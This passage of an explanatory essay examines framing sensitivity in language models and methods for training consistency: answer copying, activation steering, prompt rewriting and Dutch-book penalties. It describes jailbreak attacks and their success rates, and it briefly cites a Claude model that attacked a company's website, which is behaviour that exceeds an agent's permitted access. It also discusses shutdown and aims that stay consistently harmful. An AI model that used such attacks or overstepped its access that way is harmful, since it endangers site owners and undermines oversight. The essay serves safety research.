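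Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause unpredictable accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But a model can repeat an error without pursuing a goal. One that always gives the same wrong date for an event also has an error-incoherence of zero. Varied errors don't rule out a goal either. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

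The researchers also warn that their tasks had well-specified objectives. If developers trained a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to account for most of the model's error as its other errors shrank.

These experiments repeated questions without rewording them, although some runs used different worked examples before the question. A model could always give one answer when a question is worded in terms of gains and another when it is worded in terms of losses. Its variance would be zero under each wording, so this method would miss the framing effect.

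The same mathematics could measure description invariance if experimenters asked each question equally often in both frames. Count the safe option as 1 and the risky option as 0. Then:

total variance = average variance within each frame + variance between the frames' averages

If a model takes the safe option 90 percent of the time under gain wording and 30 percent under loss wording, and each wording is used equally often, the total variance in its choices is 0.24. The average variance within each wording accounts for 0.15 of this, and the variance between wordings accounts for 0.09. Description invariance requires only that the variance between wordings be zero. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would meet that requirement without pursuing any outcome.

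## Can invariance be trained, and what would training change?

A model rewarded only for invariance might learn to answer every question at random, so any practical method has to make answers consistent without making them worse. Some methods change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others change only the prompt or the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt.

### Copying the answer to the plain question

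The simplest kind of training shows a model many paraphrases of a question with the same answer, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) explains. Other kinds add a penalty when the model responds differently to two versions of a question. Consistency training uses the model's own answer as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

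The method needs pairs of prompts. A plain prompt might ask for the sum of 2 and 2 and offer two answers. The wrapped prompt asks the same question, but the user first says they like the wrong answer. The model answers the plain prompt, and the developer trains it to give that answer to the wrapped one. No one has to write an answer key, but if the model's plain answer is wrong, it learns to repeat the error on the wrapped prompt.

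Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They trained the model to process the text that ends both prompts as it had processed that text in the plain prompt. The table shows, in percent, how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered the same general-knowledge test without suggestions.

| | Resisted: before | Resisted: copying answers | Resisted: matching activations | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: copying answers | Accuracy: matching activations |
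|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both versions raised the Gemma models' resistance by about 10 to 15 points and reduced their accuracy only slightly. Gemini had less room to improve. Training it on old answers from GPT-3.5 instead of fresh ones cut its accuracy to 66.4 percent.

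The two versions seem to work differently inside the model. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to copy answers, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to answer two prompts the same way without processing them more similarly.

A prompt wrapped in a user's opinion is not equivalent to the original, because the opinion is extra information and sometimes good evidence. The method is also hard to apply to gain and loss frames, because neither frame is the plain one. Copying the answers from the "lives saved" version of the disease problem would probably make the model cautious in both versions, while copying from the "deaths" version would probably make it gamble in both.

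### Changing the activations as the model runs

Developers can also alter activations without retraining. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, collected a model's activations on prompts that encouraged a bias and on matching prompts that discouraged it. The average difference between the two gives a direction, v. While the model runs, the researchers subtract some of that direction from its activations h at one layer:

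h′ = h − α·v

The number α sets the method's strength. The method reduced the share of biased answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by 26 to 32 percent. The biases included being pulled towards an irrelevant number and favouring an option because of its place in a list. The second is closer to a failure of description invariance.

The effect on other abilities depended on the model. Across 25 other tests, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against judgment biases, which took a large α, but about one point or less when they steered it against social biases or list-position effects. Subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing a particular bias.

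Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, targeted framing more directly. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to stress different values, shift attention between short-term and long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. Their method, VALIGN, starts by telling the model to let its core values guide its judgment. It then adds a direction w, taken from the model's activations when asked what values it decides by, and removes the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which changes of timing and vividness had moved its activations most:

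h* = h + α·w

h′ = h* − Σ (h*·vᵢ)vᵢ

After the second step, the activations have no component along those four directions. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed when the dilemma was reframed, both for this method and for a simpler remedy, an instruction to evaluate the dilemma objectively.

| | No intervention | VALIGN | Instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 13.2 | 50.7 |
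| Mistral-7B | 21.9 | 18.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 21.1 | 53.1 |

Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers noisier rather than more sensitive to framing. Some of the original instability was also unrelated to framing, since ordinary paraphrases changed 18 to 23 percent of Llama's decisions.

These percentages count changed decisions, whether or not the change was for the better. Some rewrites also seem to alter the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reasonable moderator might treat those posts differently. Some of the changes in decision that VALIGN suppresses may therefore be sensible responses to a different situation.

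### Making the model write the other version

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply because it doesn't require access to a model's weights or activations, but its results are uneven. Huang and colleagues found that instructing models to avoid bias made them much less likely to favour an option because of its position in a list, but lowered their accuracy on judgment questions by 4.4 points.

*DeFrame* describes a more elaborate prompt. The model answers a question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four model calls per question. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced social bias by an average of 93 percent on one test and the difference in bias between frames by 92 percent.

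That test asks about people from different social groups when the text gives too little information to choose between them. One question might ask who did a task badly and another who did it well, and the right answer to both is "unknown". A model that learns to give that answer shows no bias in either frame, so the gap between frames closes too. The disease problem has no such neutral answer for the same prompt to steer the model toward.

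The rewritten question also explains only part of the improvement. On questions about disability, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.3 points to 2.1 when the model just revised its answer, and to 0.2 with the full procedure. On a test of harmful requests, the full procedure narrowed the same model's gap only from 3.1 points to 1.7. Software that restates probabilities in one standard form removes the difference more reliably, but only where it can find the probabilities.

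### A penalty for sure losses

The methods so far need a trusted answer to copy or a particular bias to remove. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that need neither, because they are calculated from the model's own answers. The penalties are based on representation theorems, which prove that answers meet certain conditions if and only if some set of probabilities or utilities fits them. The penalty is zero when such a fit exists, whatever the probabilities or utilities are.

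For probabilities, the theorem is Bruno de Finetti's, which says that a set of prices is safe from Dutch books exactly when a single probability distribution fits it. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the number of $1 tickets on that event that a dealer buys from the model, with a negative number meaning that the dealer sells. Let 1ᵢ(ω) be 1 if the event happens in the possible state of the world ω, and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is:

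L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The dealer chooses the bets that maximize its profit in the worst outcome, and the limit on total stakes keeps that profit finite. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

Take the agent that gave a probability of 0.6 to "the home team will win" and 0.5 to "the visitors will lose". The match has two possible outcomes, so the program looks for the largest guaranteed profit t that satisfies:

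- **Home team wins:** 0.4·b₁ + 0.5·b₂ ≥ t
- **Visitors win:** −0.6·b₁ − 0.5·b₂ ≥ t
- **Limit on stakes:** |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1

The solution is b₁ = −½ and b₂ = ½. The dealer sells half a ticket under the first description, buys half a ticket under the second, and makes 5 cents either way. To see that no other bets do better, multiply the first line by 0.55 and the second by 0.45, then add them:

t ≤ −0.05·b₁ + 0.05·b₂ ≤ 0.05·(|b₁| + |b₂|) ≤ 0.05

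So L = 0.05, half the difference between the two prices. This matches the earlier example, where the agent lost 10 cents on two whole tickets, or 5 cents per ticket.

This penalty appears only because the program is set up to treat the two descriptions as one event. If its list of outcomes included one in which the home team wins but the visitors don't lose, the prices would be coherent and the penalty would be zero. Andrews therefore suggests writing the formal problem first and generating several descriptions from it, so that the tester knows which ones are equivalent.

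A second penalty concerns preferences. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on masks and gloves. Under gain wording, masks cost $1 a box and gloves $2, and it buys six boxes of gloves. Under loss wording, the prices are swapped, and it buys six boxes of masks. Each time, it spent $12 when the other purchase would have cost $6. If more is better, no utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we stop treating a purchase as preferred to alternatives that cost more than half as much, so the penalty is one half.

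If the prices had been the same under both wordings, the penalty would have been zero, because a utility function could rank the two purchases as equal. The test can therefore miss a plain framing reversal unless the prices vary too. Drawing prices at random, as Andrews recommends, makes exact ties almost impossible. A third penalty checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain how a model spreads money over uncertain outcomes.

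Andrews would apply each penalty within a fixed role, such as a forecaster estimating the chance of rain, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A model asked to argue as a cautious insurer and then as an optimistic founder is describing two agents with different beliefs and values. Penalizing differences between the two answers would punish the model for doing what the user asked. But the tester then has to decide what counts as a role. If "a doctor who counts survivors" and "a doctor who counts deaths" were two roles, the penalty wouldn't apply to the framing effect in the disease problem.

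### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

Training for accuracy can also make answers more consistent. If two forecasts of one event are each within 5 percentage points of its true probability, they can't be more than 10 points apart, so making both more accurate further limits how much they can differ.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions based on news reports, such as which country would host the COP30 climate conference. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. After training, the model's inconsistency between paraphrases fell by 33 percent when measured by what a trader could gain from it, and by 17 percent on a statistical measure.

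However, inconsistency between a statement and its negation rose by 46 and 37 percent. This matters for framing because "a 60 percent chance that it works" and "a 40 percent chance that it doesn't" differ in this way. Across all ten types of check in the detailed results, inconsistency fell by 15 and 4 percent, though the paper's main text gives improvements of 44 and 19 percent. Accuracy training seems to improve consistency on average, but each kind of rewording still needs its own test.

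A developer can also train for accuracy and consistency at once. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave a second model GPT-5.1's forecasts and written reasoning for groups of related questions. They trained this model to be accurate, to respect the logical relations between the questions, and to stay near the original forecasts. On new questions, the forecasting error fell by 9.3 percent and inconsistency fell by 82 to 90 percent. Without the written reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7 percent, which suggests that the model used the reasoning to judge which forecast to trust.

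### Which answer the training keeps

An inconsistency between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent at 0.40, and by at least 5 percent at 0.50. The second can't be likelier than the first. Moving both to 0.45 removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was correct and is now wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, and this is guaranteed because the change is the smallest that restores consistency. Other repairs can increase the error. When an untrained model reconciled the forecasts, they became perfectly consistent, but the error rose by 4 percent.

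Penalizing only disagreement permits much worse results. In the basketball example, the penalty is zero if both prices become 0.55, but also if both become 0.01. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that training only for identical predictions can collapse into a trivial solution, so it adds a term for correct answers, as Dragonevskiy did when training against a trader. When accuracy can be measured reliably, the aims of accuracy and consistency can support each other. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that models for scoring robots' performance became both more accurate and more consistent when trained to give equal scores under paraphrased instructions.

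Values have no such measure. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 requests under one wording and to 10 different requests under another. Training could make its answers consistent across wordings by making the answers to all 20 requests safe or all of them unsafe. Irpan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They avoided the unsafe result by training only on requests that the model refused in plain form. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

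Consistency training can therefore give people who consider framing sensitivity dangerous only part of what they want. It would make a bad answer easier to find, since any wording would expose it, but somebody would still have to find and correct it. People who expect incoherence to protect us have more reason to worry. If an agent pursues a harmful aim under one description and drops it under another, training could extend the aim to both. On their view, developers should be confident of an agent's aims before making them consistent.

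### Ignoring too much

Training a model to ignore irrelevant text could also teach it to ignore relevant text. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their tests weren't exhaustive. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, but notes that much of models' power comes from inferring things about users and responding accordingly. A manager who learned to treat "made 40 percent of his shots" and "missed 60 percent" identically would overlook whatever the speaker's choice of words revealed.

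A test of robots suggests how to detect this fault. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares a robot's success rate when it receives the correct instruction with its rate when it receives a wrong one:

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time with the correct instruction and 20 percent with a wrong one scores 0.75. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time with either instruction scores zero. Paraphrases wouldn't affect the second robot, but only because it ignores the instruction. Tests of language models could likewise pair each harmless rewording with a small edit that changes the facts, such as "300 will die" in place of "400 will die". A good agent should treat the rewording as the same problem and recognize that the edit changes it.

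This fault would undermine both safety positions. The Claude model that attacked a company's website did so less often when a banner said access was not permitted. An agent trained to disregard such text would be harder for an attacker to manipulate, but also harder for a website's owner to stop. People who favour deliberate gaps in an agent's preferences have the same problem with shutdown, because they need an agent that stays neutral however someone describes the shutdown but still recognises an order to stop.

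### Wordings left out of training

A model may also learn a narrower rule than its developers intended. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to copy its answers to plain requests cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests written in a similar style, down from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. A model that had learned to ignore the style would have answered these as it answered plain requests. Every jailbreak in the training data ended in a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse because of the style. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would correct this.

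The other methods have similar limits. Hwang and colleagues used changes in timing and vividness to build the directions their method removes. Without that step, timing changes altered 45.6 percent of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2 percent with no intervention, so the rest of the method didn't protect the model by itself. Huang and colleagues' bias directions didn't transfer between models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends consistency training to four more kinds of attack, including one in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, but attackers can keep inventing new kinds.

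A model trained for invariance might pass tests that resemble its training and still be open to manipulation through a phrase that nobody tried. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping whole types of rewording out of training and using them as tests. Holding back individual sentences of a familiar type wouldn't reveal the weakness. Training might also make an agent pursue a bad aim under all the common wordings and waver only under rare ones. The remaining incoherence would then rarely interrupt the agent in ordinary use, so people can't rely on it to limit the damage.
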